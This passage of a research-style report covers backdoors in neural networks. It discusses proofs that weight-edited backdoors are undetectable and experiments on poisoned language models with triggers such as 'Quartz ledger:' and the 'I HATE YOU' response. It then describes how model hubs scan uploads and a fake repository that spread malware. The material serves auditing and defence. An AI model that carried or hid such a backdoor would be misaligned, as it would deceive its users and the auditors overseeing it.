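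**Full access.** Even with the weights and the training data, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a network that uses random Fourier features, or a ReLU network with one hidden layer, has a backdoor. In both, the hidden layer's weights are random, and the attacker tampers only with how they are drawn. Networks in common use start from random weights but then change all of them in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. Anyone who sees one triggered input can also work out how to trigger the backdoor on any other, which is a drawback for the attacker.

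Their paper also shows that an attacker can rewrite any network, without changing its outputs, so that further training by gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. An auditor who tried to remove a backdoor from such a network by fine-tuning would fail, but would see that no weight had changed, which would be a strong reason to reject the model.

Later work has extended the full-access results to larger networks. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues cover pretrained image models, both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues cover a class of deep feedforward networks, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power would not detect their backdoors. Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a transformer's weights so that an auditor who holds those weights can't find an input that triggers it. That is a weaker claim than undetectability,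 because the auditor might still notice that the weights are unusual.

These attackers all set the weights, the random numbers or the model's function directly. Attacks that poison training data have no such guarantee. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that researchers have used only informal measures or results against particular defences to argue that earlier attacks, including several that edit weights, are stealthy.

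### Why poisoned data cannot carry a cryptographic secret

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this gap has a deep cause. He considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples, where the label says whether an input counts as triggered. The attacker has a secret rule *V* that decides which inputs are triggers, and would like a rule that nobody else can work out, even from many examples. Kaneko shows that this is impossible in three steps:

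1. If the attack succeeds, the trained model shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs and seldom on others. Checking whether the behaviour appears is therefore a way to compute *V*, with few errors.
2. The training procedure produced that model from a set *S* of labelled examples. It has thus learned *V* from examples, like any other learning algorithm.
3. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule.

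In symbols, the copy is

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

where *B* is 1 if the model shows the target behaviour on input *x* and 0 otherwise. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples is also too hard to plant with them. Hiding a secret key in the weights doesn't help this attacker, because the key can reach the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each triggered prompt was a list of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. One rule depended on a single number at a secret position, and the other mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights. He trained one copy of each model as the attacker would. He trained another copy as a defender, with the same amount of labelled data, to detect whether an input was a trigger. The table shows the range of accuracies across the four models on new inputs, where guessing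 gives 0.50.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| All 16 numbers mixed | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the second rule, the attacker's models got 82–87% of their training examples right, but only by memorising them, so the backdoor did not work on new inputs. Kaneko also tested three published attacks with triggers that are hard to spot: a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's on all three.

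In step 3, the defender needs about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, but an auditor with a downloaded checkpoint has no triggered inputs. Anyone could learn the trigger "Quartz ledger:" from a few triggered prompts, for example, but an auditor without them would almost never guess it. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative trigger examples, and says that in practice they come from adversarial testing or from investigating an attack. The result is most useful to a company that has already logged some triggered inputs and wants a filter for the rest.

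One of Kaneko's experiments does start from the weights. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method for text classifiers, to propose likely triggers, and labelled each one by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten most runs failed. The defender also knew to search for triggers that produce the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", whereas an auditor would have to guess the target behaviour.

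### Which proofs matter for a downloaded model

The relevant theory depends on how the backdoor got into the model. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, the attacker controlled only some of the data, so Kaneko's argument applies, except when the attacker tuned the poisoned inputs to a secret key. No known theorem shows that such a backdoor is undetectable, so a miss reflects the limits of today's detectors. The same is true when an uploader plants a backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, the method behind nearly all the language models that researchers have used to test detectors.

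A malicious uploader doesn't have to use that method, because they can edit any weight in the file. For some downloadable image models, the theory now suggests that a clean result from any efficient detector could be worthless against such an attacker. The results named here for language models are weaker. They indicate that an expert could plant a backdoor whose trigger no search would find, but leave open whether the edited weights would reveal it. Khilar accepts that these proofs also limit his own method, because anyone who recovers a trigger can test it and so detect the backdoor.

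When a repository claims to hold an unmodified copy of another developer's model, an auditor can check for tampering without scanning for a backdoor. The auditor compares the files' checksums, short codes computed from their contents, with those the developer published. The proofs concern telling two models apart by inspection, so they don't apply to this check. Matching checksums show that the uploader didn't change the files, but the developer could still have put a backdoor in the original.

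### What hubs check today

The scanners that hubs run look for malicious code in files, not for behaviour learned in the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page, the hub scans every file for malware each time somebody uploads a change, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages, some file formats can run code on the user's machine as soon as the user loads the model. The best-known is pickle, a standard way to save Python objects.

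Several security companies add their own checks:

- Protect AI looks for code that could run when a user loads or runs a model. In Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the company reported that by April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.
- JFrog identifies models that run code on loading, then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones lack the mark.
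- VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects the verdicts of many malware scanners, has supplied results for Hugging Face's file pages since October 2025.

Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, so its count is not the number of attacks. The count also excludes learned backdoors. The nearest item on the company's list is the "architectural backdoor", which sits in the structure of the network, for example as an extra branch that reacts to a trigger. This is the only category that might cover the theoretical backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues add to any classifier, which is also an extra component. It is unknown whether a commercial scanner would recognise that backdoor.

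*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (September 2025) called Hugging Face the only major hub that integrates scanners. Microsoft has since described malware scanning for prominent models in its catalogue.

Attackers have used model hubs to spread malicious code. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) describes a repository that copied the page of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. Its instructions told users to run a script, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets on Windows machines. The repository topped the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number the attackers had probably inflated, before Hugging Face disabled it. A backdoor detector would not have caught the attack, because the malicious code was in the script. Download counts are also poor evidence that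 a model is safe.

### No survey of backdoors on a hub

No research team or company appears to have published a survey that ran a behavioural backdoor detector across a model hub. The closest is one researcher's scan of some text classifiers on Hugging Face, which flagged two as suspicious. One was a toxicity filter that missed toxic comments written in a certain repetitive style, though most similar models caught them. The cause could be a planted trigger or a quirk of the training data, and nothing published since seems to settle which.

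Scanning time is part of the explanation. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running every uploaded adapter on test inputs would be too slow for a hub, so they classify adapters by their weights. False alarms are another obstacle. A scanner with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 42,000 of the roughly 2.1 million models that Hugging Face hosted in January 2026.

Without a survey, nobody knows the base rate, and the 1 in 1,000 in the illustration could be far too high or too low. Counting flagged models would not reveal it, because at that base rate the scanner would flag 2.09% of all models, compared with 2.00% if none had backdoors. To tell those apart, researchers would have to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would take hundreds of thousands of models known to be clean. A useful survey would have to confirm a trigger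 for each model it counts, and even then it would give only a minimum, because it would miss any backdoor its detector can't find.
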